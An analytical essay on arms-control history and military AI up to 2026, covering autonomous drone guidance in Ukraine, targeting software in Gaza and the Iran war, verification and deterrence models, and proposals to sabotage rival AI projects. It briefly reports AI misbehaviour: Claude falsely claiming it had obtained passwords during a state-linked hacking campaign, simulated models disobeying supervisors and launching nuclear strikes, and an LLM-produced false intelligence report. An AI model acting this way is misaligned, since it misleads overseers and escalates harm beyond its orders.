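This record is surprisingly good for something Scharre and Lamberth call an exception. One reason is that the table starts from attempts to limit weapons, so it leaves out most weapons that nobody tried to limit. Also, only half of the 26 successes restrict how armies fight. The others cover things like nuclear tests, exports of chemical technology and weapons on the moon, and a country can keep weapons off the moon without giving up anything it wants in a war.

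Some of the verdicts are generous. The table lists the cluster ban as generally successful, although the accompanying text describes its effect on restraint as mixed. It counts Japan's disputed limits on guns as a success. It records the 1899 declaration on gas shells as a failure but the Hague rule against poison as a success, even though the gas attacks of 1915 arguably broke both. Chemical weapons appear in at least four entries and mines in two, so the table has fewer independent cases than entries. Scharre and Lamberth developed their factors from the same history they use to illustrate them, so the factors' good fit with that history does not test the theory.

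Wan and colleagues classify a database of 128 agreements, made between 1817 and 2021, by how each agreement checks on its members. This avoids having to judge whether the agreements succeeded. At the strictest level, an independent body can inspect. At the next, countries report on themselves, and below that they can only raise concerns with each other. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements have no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent inspection in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

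These figures come from a two-day research event and describe what the agreements provide for, not whether countries kept them. The ban on expanding bullets has no inspectors and has largely held, perhaps because army doctors can recognise the wounds. Inspection matters more for weapons that a country can build or store in secret. The figures also count every agreement equally, so a minor regional agreement has the same weight as a treaty on nuclear missiles.

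Governments have also held back some weapons without a treaty. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, lists technologies that governments delayed, abandoned or never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons meant to spread "death dust". Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered.

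Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that armies built and forget the ones they didn't. When people hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume it could never have worked. This is a fair warning, but his list of cases of restraint has the opposite bias, because it leaves out the dangerous technologies that governments went on to build. The list also mixes very different cases. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as risky, and the flying shuttle, a weaving tool, came late because nobody had thought of it. Maas describes the essay as a work in progress and accepts that the reasons for abandoning a project are often hard to separate.

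A weapon's usefulness alone would explain much of the pattern in these surveys. Governments have kept bans on weapons that offered them little, such as bullets whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, and broken limits on submarines and bombers when they thought those weapons might win a war. But usefulness in these surveys is mostly judged in hindsight, when years of neglect may have made a weapon look useless, as with gas. A fairer test would rate each weapon's usefulness from staff papers written before the ban, much as Legro proposed to measure norms before a war.

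Scharre and Lamberth object that if military value were all that mattered, many more armies would use gas, because even the threat of it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. The objection is weaker against an enemy that can reply with gas, since the side that started would then have to wear masks too. Germany's saw-backed bayonet in the First World War is harder to explain by military value alone. It was handy for cutting wood, but Germany withdrew it after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught carrying one. The non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 is harder still to explain this way, but the table leaves it out, though it has entries for nuclear tests, stocks and missiles.

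## How AI has been used in war up to 2026, and how useful it has been

The staff papers that would show how useful armed forces expect military AI to be are still secret. Outsiders rely on wreckage and on accounts from soldiers, officials and manufacturers, many of whom have something to sell or defend. This evidence shows fairly well which uses have spread, but much less well how often the systems make mistakes.

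### A disputed first in Libya

In 2020 the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli drove back the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that drones had hunted down Haftar's retreating convoys. One of the weapons it named was the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition (a drone that circles an area, then dives into a target and explodes). The panel called it a lethal autonomous weapon that could attack without a data link to an operator.

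The panel did not describe any particular attack in which a Kargu-2 picked its own target, or say that one had killed anybody, but many news reports took its account to be the first case of a machine choosing to kill someone. The manufacturer replied that the drone attacks only on an operator's command. Wreckage alone could hardly show whether an operator was in control, because a drone that can search for targets looks the same afterward whether it flew itself or a pilot flew it by hand. The case shows that armies could buy such a weapon by 2020, but it is poor evidence that anyone used one without an operator.

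### Drones that finish the attack themselves

The record from Ukraine is much fuller. Many of the drones there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies into the target using the picture from an onboard camera. The picture and the pilot's commands usually travel by radio, which both armies jam. The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*, citing Reuters, describes thousands of drones crashing because of jamming. The signal is also weakest when the pilot most needs it, because trees and hills block it as the drone dives towards a tank.

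Terminal guidance solves this problem by letting the drone fly the last stretch itself. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. A small computer on the drone then finds the same object in each picture, measures how far it has drifted from the centre and steers to bring it back, even if the link fails. Ukrainian companies sell this software in separate modules that fit many kinds of drone, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

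Long-range drones also have to find their way to the target area, where jammers interfere with satellite navigation. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) explains that these drones compare the roads, rivers and contours below them with stored satellite images. Near the target, their software looks for military equipment in the live video.

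Under the distinction that the chair of the United Nations group drew in 2026, a drone that flies to an area and looks for tanks is selecting a target, but one that follows a tank its pilot has marked is not. The same camera and computer can do both jobs, so counts of "AI drones" usually don't separate the two.

According to the website Trench Art, AI guidance spread widely among small FPV drones in 2025 and among longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets in Russia in three months (Rozouvan, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, 2026). The Hornet has a range of more than 200 kilometres and can detect, track and attack targets autonomously, but nobody has said how many of the 10,000 chose their own targets. Its manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy,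 was founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026).

Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that drones carry out over 95 per cent of strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). This much larger figure has little to do with AI, because it includes every drone with a human pilot.

Ukraine also uses terminal guidance to defend its cities from Shahed-type drones, which Russia uses for long-range attacks. Ukrainian interceptor drones made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on them between November 2025 and June 2026, according to a New York Times report that the blogger JL (2026) reposted. With more autonomy, the interceptors could take off by themselves as soon as radar detected an attack.

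### How much the guidance adds

Kateryna Bondar, who studies the war at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a Ukrainian drone unit, found that 43 per cent of his team's flights hit the intended target without such guidance. The two rates without guidance probably differ because of how much jamming there was and which flights each of them counted. None of these figures show whether the targets were lawful.

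The guidance is so cheap that it would be worth buying even if the estimates were badly wrong. Let c be the price of a drone, m the price of the module, and p and p′ the chances of a hit without and with it. An army then pays c/p per hit without the module and (c + m)/p′ with it, so the module pays for itself when

p′/p > (c + m)/c.

One Ukrainian module reportedly costs about $50. If it is fitted to a $500 drone, it pays for itself once it raises the hit rate by a tenth, for example from 15 to 16.5 per cent. A rise from 15 to 75 per cent would cut the cost of a hit from about $3,300 to about $730. These figures leave out the pilots, who are harder to replace than drones.

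Bohdan, a Ukrainian soldier whose unit tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and had trouble with vehicles moving over uneven ground. In the same article, Vitaliy Goncharuk, who used to chair Ukraine's committee on AI, said Russia had found a simpler way around jamming by connecting its drones to optical fibre, which jammers can't block. He thought this was far more effective than AI-based targeting. But a drone has to carry and unwind its own cable, so fibre is little help to a Hornet flying 200 kilometres.

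The errors are harder to count. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), a Ukrainian soldier called Illia praised the guidance but said he had seen it lock onto a target "regardless of whether it’s a civilian vehicle or not". Russian troops have used civilian cars and clothes to avoid drones, which makes such mistakes more likely. A pilot can make the same mistake, but can also turn the drone away at the last moment if the radio link holds.

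Russia has similar drones. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer module with readable object-recognition code in the wreckage of one. The code is good evidence of what the drone could do, but weaker evidence that no pilot had marked the target, and the investigators belong to one side in the war. Russia can build these drones without special military parts. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identified 705 AI-related components. More than half came from American companies, and most were ordinary commercial electronics.

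### Target lists in Gaza

Israel used software in the Gaza war mainly to find targets. The Gospel proposes buildings to attack, and Lavender proposes people. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes both as high-precision targeting systems that use satellite images, intercepted messages and drone footage. Precision here means hitting the chosen place, whereas the dispute over Lavender is about how the army chose its targets.

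In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account in +972 Magazine based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the AI system Lavender scored residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people. According to the account, the army let officers rely on the list after a check of a sample found that Lavender was right about nine times in ten. Some officers said they spent about twenty seconds on each name before approving an attack, mostly to make sure that the target was a man. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

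The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to make sure it met the legal conditions for an attack. Both sides therefore agree that the software existed and that a person approved each strike, but they disagree about how much work that person did. Outsiders cannot check this without the army's records.

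Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while its new system had produced 100 in a day. But a longer list helps an army win only if the extra targets matter, and a staff that counts targets may lose sight of this. RAF intelligence officers made a similar mistake about German morale in 1940.

### Maven in the Iran war

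The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began with Google in 2017 to recognise objects in large amounts of battlefield data. The software company Palantir later took over the work. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Maven as a single program in which staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. The program can suggest targets, rank them and recommend weapons.

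The United States used Maven on a large scale in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them.

Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did inside Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) says that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, and Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. These accounts may partly describe the same work, since moving an old entry to the top of a list could count as suggesting a target. The public evidence does not show how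 often Claude proposed a place that no human analyst had already listed.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, none older than 13, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

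The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported in March that American investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible for the strike. In September, experts working for the United Nations Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that this strike and another in the town of Lamerd were war crimes, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

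The mistake began years earlier. American databases still listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards after part of it had become a school. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Albergotti notes that a simple internet search could have found the school. An intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the note went unseen and that the relevant computer systems did not share information. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency until President Trump made it a main target of the war.

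Someone could still have caught the mistake in 2026. Senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date, Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings were part of the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

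No published evidence shows that AI put the school on the target list. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed human analysts. They said the site was probably on a list the military had built over decades, whereas AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can compare old and new images and read far more public information. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that the tools in use that morning would have caught the error. The CNN reporting suggests a different problem, that people overrode warnings the software had already produced.

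AI may still have contributed by making the attack faster. Commanders who can plan in minutes what used to take days can attack far more places on the first day, but the people who check those places don't work any faster. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike. No one has confirmed whether the rush at Minab came from the software, the order to open the war with a very large attack, or both. Slower planning might have delayed the strike on the school without preventing it, if the wrong entry in the files had gone uncorrected.

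Investigators examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, according to The New York Times, but the official inquiry has not settled the question in public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, declined to comment on whether AI had played a part. Members of Congress say that Central Command received a first version of the investigators' report in April. In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may be protecting their own agencies.

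The military has responded by using more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relies on Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to Maven, which can now flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Maven still cannot correct the official databases by itself, and its warnings will help only if commanders take the time to read them.

### Hacking and staff work

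Armed forces say very little about their cyber agents, and most of the detailed evidence comes from companies that catch intruders. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes wrongly reported that it had obtained working passwords. The case shows that such agents save labour, but because it was spying in peacetime, it does not show what they would add in a war.

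Language models have spread into staff work with less notice. They have a role in Maven, and Mishra and colleagues report that researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China used a model from the company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. Mishra and colleagues think models could also help fewer analysts write war-game scenarios. These uses save staff time, but there is no good public evidence on whether they improve decisions.

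### What an army would lose by abstaining

If armies hold back weapons because the weapons are of limited use, we would expect them to give up the uses of AI that add little to what they already have. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each of the main uses adds. "Alternative" means the best way to do the job without that use of AI.

| Use of AI | Alternative | Loss from giving it up |
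|---|---|---|
| Following a target that a pilot has marked | Fibre-optic drones, or more drones | Large, especially at long range |
| Searching for vehicles beyond radio range | Missiles aimed at fixed coordinates | Large against moving targets |
| Intercepting attack drones | Human pilots, guns, missiles | Large in a mass attack |
| Choosing individual people to attack | A pilot who looks and decides | Small in towns, larger at an empty front |
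| Approving fixed targets without a fresh check | Hours of work by analysts | Small |
| Finding moving targets in masses of data | More analysts | Large |
| Ordering a nuclear launch | A human leader | Very small |

Autonomy is easiest to justify in interceptors. They have only seconds to act, and there are few civilians in the sky to hit by mistake, although falling wreckage can still kill people. Limiting their autonomy would greatly weaken a defender and protect very few people.

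At the other extreme, an army loses little by taking a few hours to recheck each fixed target, because a building will usually be in the same place tomorrow. The exception is the first day of a surprise attack, when ships and people may leave the site before the missiles arrive. Even then, an army could check the oldest entries on its target list first, because a wrong entry can do great harm, as it did at Minab.

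The use of AI to target individual people is harder to judge. According to the New York Times report that JL reposted, some systems can already single out enemy soldiers. On an evacuated front line with heavy jamming, such a system might save the lives of many soldiers on the side using it. In a town, it would have to tell a fighter in civilian clothes from his neighbour, which people often get wrong as well. A rule allowing these systems only in certain places would therefore give up less military benefit than a complete ban, but it would lack the simplicity that helped the ban on gas.

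An army can also give up some of a system's abilities and keep the rest. Most of the measured gain from terminal guidance comes after a person has marked the target, so an army could require a person to do this and still get most of the benefit from small drones. This would be harder with Hornets deep inside Russia, where there may be no link for asking a person, and submarine captains had a similar problem in 1915.

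### Held back or not ready

Much of the apparent restraint in military AI may only reflect technology that doesn't work well enough yet. Albergotti writes that language models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions, so an army loses nothing yet by not letting them. Bohdan's unit likewise found AI targeting too raw to rely on. Ukraine adopted the technology quickly once it worked, first in small drones and then in larger ones, which suggests that little besides its performance had delayed adoption. Bondar told an interviewer that Ukraine had no regulation limiting military AI because it needed something efficient against Russian troops.

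Some soldiers want limits on AI. Vasyl, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, told AI Frontiers that AI should only guide munitions to coordinates that people had programmed in advance. This would mean holding back, because Ukraine already has drones that can do more. But by October 2026, Radio Svoboda had quoted praise for software that spots a target a kilometre away, before the pilot has seen it.

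It is harder to tell whether the Pentagon insists that human commanders decide on every Maven strike out of principle or because it sensibly doubts that the software is good enough. The two motives will lead to different behaviour only when officers believe the software makes fewer mistakes than they do. If they still require a person's approval then, even when waiting for it means losing targets, the software's limited usefulness will no longer explain the requirement.

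## Would fear of retaliation restrain military AI?

Each side in a reciprocal limit has to notice when the other breaks it, which is a serious problem for a limit on autonomous weapons. Soldiers in a gas attack know at once that the enemy has broken a limit on gas, but soldiers attacked by a drone cannot know whether a person chose the target. As the dispute over Libya showed, even the wreckage may not reveal this. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) lists this problem among the three main reasons why AI will be hard to control, along with AI's many uses and the fact that nobody yet knows which of them will matter in battle.

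Jamming gives a partial clue about whether drones are choosing their own targets. If an army jams every radio link over a road and drones still hit trucks there, pilots were probably not steering them by radio at the end. But the drones may have been trailing fibre-optic cable, or following trucks that pilots had marked before the link failed. Code from a captured drone would not settle this either. If a rule requires a person to choose each target, an operator may break it by changing one setting, and can change it back before the next flight.

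When two armies face each other at a front, each knows whose drones are attacking it, but the victim of a cyberattack by AI agents may see the damage without knowing who sent the agents. Anthropic could report on the 2025 hacking campaign because the intruders were using its model. If a state runs a model on its own computers, no company is in a position to notice.

### What a reply would cost

German officers feared retaliation with gas in 1944 because it would have fallen on unprotected cities. An army that lets drones search for vehicles seems to have less to fear from an enemy that does the same. Each side would lose more trucks but also destroy more of the other's. Both might end up slightly worse off than if neither had started, or no worse off, so the threat of retaliation would do little to deter them. Retaliation with drones that hunt individual people in towns would be more frightening,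 provided each side has towns within the other's range.

Software that proposes targets fits the theory worst. People under attack can retaliate for being bombed, but they have no way of knowing whether an officer spent twenty seconds or an hour on each target, so they cannot make their retaliation depend on it. A hasty target list of their own would also do little harm unless they had the weapons to strike the targets on it, and in Gaza and Iran the side with the software had far more weapons.

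Russia and Ukraine are much more evenly matched in drones, and AI may spread further. Lamberth and Scharre note that free equivalents of GPT-3, a language model, and DALL·E, an image generator, appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. As AI spreads, more countries can retaliate in kind, which helps reciprocity between any two enemies. But more countries must also accept a limit before anyone can rely on it.

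The speed of retaliation favours restraint, because an army whose drones can already search for targets autonomously may only have to switch the function on to reply. But the side that used it first can switch it off just as fast. It could use autonomous search for the first two days of an offensive, then start following the rules again before anyone had collected evidence.

### A larger temptation and mistaken accusations

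The repeated-game condition for restraint was dq/(1 − d) ≥ (T − R)/(R − P), where T, R and P are the payoffs from a breach, mutual restraint and mutual use, d is the weight on the next period and q is the chance of detection. The earlier example used T = 5. If surprise use of autonomous weapons is worth more, so that T = 9, with R = 3 and P = 1 as before, the right-hand side rises from 1 to 3. At d = 0.9, restraint then requires a detection chance of about 0.33 instead of 0.11. At d = 0.75, detection has to be certain, and at d = 0.6, even certain detection would not be enough.

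These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the payoffs, but they show why detection matters more for AI than for gas. A larger gain requires better detection, and a limit on software is harder to observe than a limit on shells.

The errors considered so far have all been missed breaches. An army may also believe it has found a breach when there was none. Let f be the chance in each period that such a mistake ends restraint. If f is 1 per cent, restraint lasts 100 periods on average, and half the time it ends within 69. The average is more than eight years if a period is a month, but little more than three months if it is a day.

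False alarms also make cheating more attractive, because a limit that will probably collapse anyway is worth less. Each period of restraint is worth R − P more than mutual use, and restraint survives to the next period with probability 1 − f. Its total extra value is therefore (R − P)/(1 − d(1 − f)). A breach gains T − R now and raises the chance of losing that future from f to q, so restraint pays when

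d(q − f)(R − P)/(1 − d(1 − f)) ≥ T − R.

When f = 0, this is the same as the earlier condition. With T = 9 and d = 0.9, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent raises the required chance of detection from 0.33 to 0.37, and a rate of 10 per cent raises it to 0.73. An army that lowers its standard of proof to catch more breaches will usually also accuse the innocent more often, and the two effects can cancel out.

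AI can itself produce false alarms. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the mistake and the plans that followed from it in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had produced the report with a language model, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle's title overstates the known facts, because preparing to stop a ship is several steps short of war. But the error still went far up the chain of command, even though the analyst was supposed to be supervising the model.

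Commanders might also ask a model how to respond to a suspected breach. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All of them escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options, though peaceful actions were more common. In a 2025 test of twelve newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. Both sets of models are now out of date, and a simulation has no real victims. Still, an adviser that occasionally overreacts is most dangerous where a limit depends on both sides overlooking accidents, as the German army did with gas in 1939 and 1941.

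### Making breaches visible

Inspectors have solved similar problems with nuclear missiles. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that told the two missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, point out that nuclear checks of this kind rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. AI has no equivalent, because researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence about a model's behaviour that all their colleagues would accept.

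Lamberth and Scharre suggest letting inspectors examine the software, but note that a country could update its drones as soon as the inspectors left, far faster than it could build a missile. Devices that monitor the software continuously would catch the change, but they would also raise an alarm if an army made an innocent improvement just before a war. Fixing the permitted code permanently in the chip would prevent quick changes, but it would also stop an army from repairing a fault or adapting to a new kind of jamming, which armies in Ukraine could hardly accept.

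Governments could instead limit something they can see. If they feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whether or not the drones had any AI. Cold War treaties did much the same when they limited whole classes of missiles instead of only those with nuclear warheads. Such a rule would be as clear as "no gas", but it would increase T because it would take away the cheapest effective weapon many armies have, including the versions that a person flies. A ban on small armed drones only over towns would take less away from armies, but the two sides would have to agree on where a town ends.

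Much of the verification research from 2025 and 2026 deals with training very large models, because this requires thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of power. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set size. Companies would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint body would compare them with lists of chips and ask for access if the two did not match. Some chips might one day provide proof of how their owner had used them without disclosing the details of the training.

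Daley's main worry is that giving inspectors enough access to reassure one side also exposes the other side's secrets. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they were also a chance to spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. AI may make this problem worse, because better analysis lets inspectors detect more violations but also infer more secrets from the same records.

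*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, finds it unclear how the many proposed checks would work together, since one check can create a gap in another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on evading such checks. This is sensible if the government has a lot to gain, but it sets a much higher standard than most arms treaties have had to meet.

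None of this would do much to restrain the use of drones. The software that recognises a tank runs on a small module, and an army can train it without a huge data centre. Even for large models, Lamberth and Scharre note, controls on chips work best during training, because running a finished model takes far less computing power and a stolen copy works as well as the original. Training also needs fewer chips as methods improve. Between 2012 and 2021, the computation needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months. A limit on training could therefore slow the spread of the most capable models, but soldiers would still not know who or what had chosen the target.

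### Rules for accidental encounters

A more modest proposal is to reduce false alarms. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for warships and military aircraft that met at sea. Lamberth and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on the same model for uncrewed vessels. It could specify how close such a vessel may come to another ship and how an armed one should signal before using force. Each navy could write its own software, because the rules would cover only what the vessel does.

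This proposal meets the conditions for reciprocity unusually well because other ships can see how a vessel behaves, and both navies lose if a collision turns into a battle. It also builds on existing rules for crewed ships, including agreements between the United States and China. A software update could change a vessel's behaviour overnight, but other ships would see the change at the first encounter.

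An incidents agreement is a confidence-building measure, meaning that it makes conduct more predictable without limiting weapons. It would help most in peacetime or early in a crisis, because two navies that are already shooting at each other have no reason to keep their uncrewed ships apart. The same approach would fail for AI in nuclear command, where there is no outward behaviour to watch until it is too late.

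### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Fear of retaliation might not restrain a country that expected AI to leave its enemy permanently unable to retaliate. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that a country with sole control of it might dominate all others, and that rivals would therefore attack the project before it was finished. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Countries would be holding back from building a weapon, whereas most of the historical cases concern holding back from using one.

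A rival might begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training, then escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja later stressed that the scheme relies on prevention. They argued that a saboteur need not wait for an attack or even reveal its identity, because a government that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it.

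In the repeated game, sabotage lowers the expected value of T but does not change P. Suppose holding back is worth 3, dominance is worth 100 and a sabotaged project leaves its owner with 1. Sabotage must then succeed about 98 times in 100 before holding back becomes the better choice. These numbers are invented too, but any very large prize gives a similar result.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raises a further objection. A country that gives up its project under threat loses it, and so does a country that carries on and suffers sabotage. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the country may as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still slow a determined rival and force it to spend money on protection. A rival that continued despite repeated warnings would also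 reveal its intentions, which could justify harsher steps. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to delay a rival, but it implies that the threat alone may not deter one.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that favours stopping advanced AI development, argues that sabotage would probably only delay a rival's AI project. If a model is corrupted, its developers can restore a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both slowed down but continued.

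History offers some support for the idea that governments will try to sabotage rivals' AI projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American ones on North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of German nuclear work in the Second World War. But Germany was already at war with the Allies, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the countries that attacked them. North Korea still went on to build the bomb. None of these cases shows a nuclear power tolerating another's attack on its most valuable industry.

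### Where to draw the line

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because it has a clear red line, since a country knows when it is under nuclear attack. Hendrycks and his colleagues propose drawing the line for AI at fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. MIRI objects that a project could approach this gradually, with no single step that would obviously justify an attack. It also argues that the plan is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections nobody can tell when to carry out the threat. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which satellites and trade records can reveal. That line is easier to monitor, but countries would have to give up much more useful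 AI to stay behind it.

A government could see a breach where there is none, or miss a real one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which China buys chips for an ordinary cloud service and the United States takes this for a bid for dominance. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed far less hardware than they expected. If missing a breach means permanent subjection, a frightened government will attack on weak evidence, and its rival, knowing this, may attack first.

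Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts automated research takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and no enemy has brought down the American power grid. But as with other cases of non-use, this doesn't show that the threat worked, since enemies may have lacked the means or any reason to attack. Their better argument is that a race to superintelligence would frighten governments whether or not anybody had a theory of deterrence, so agreed red lines and inspections could only help.

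The critics' most useful disagreement is about whether data centres should be easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid protecting them in ways that rivals would see as an escalation, so that sabotage remains a credible threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became hard to sabotage by stealth or cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend instead that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They expect this to discourage attacks. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also prefers restraint and resilience on both sides to threats of preventive war.

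The better advice depends on how much the winner of the race would gain. If a lead of a few months brings only a temporary advantage, resilient countries can let a rival go first. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both countries. But Daley points out that if the leader expects lasting dominance, it has little reason even to warn its rival of what it is doing. If it wins outright, its rival will have no later chance to punish it.

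### Which uses fit best

The table applies these conditions to particular limits. The last column is a judgement about reciprocity alone and leaves norms and military culture aside.

| Limit | Can the enemy see a breach? | Would a reply in kind hurt? | Chance of reciprocal restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe conduct of uncrewed ships in peacetime | Yes | Yes | Good |
| No cyber agents against power grids or hospitals | The damage, but often not the sender | Yes, between equals | Fair |
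| No small armed drones over towns | Yes | Yes, if both have towns in range | Fair |
| No superintelligence project | In part | Not once the project has succeeded | Poor |
| No autonomous search for vehicles | Hardly | A little | Poor |
| A fresh human check of every target | No | Hardly | Very poor |

Fear of retaliation therefore protects people least where targeting mistakes have already been most controversial. In both Gaza and Minab, the attacker used software that the victims could not observe, against an enemy that could not retaliate in kind. Limits on where a weapon goes or what it hits are the most likely to hold, because the other side can observe these without reading any code.

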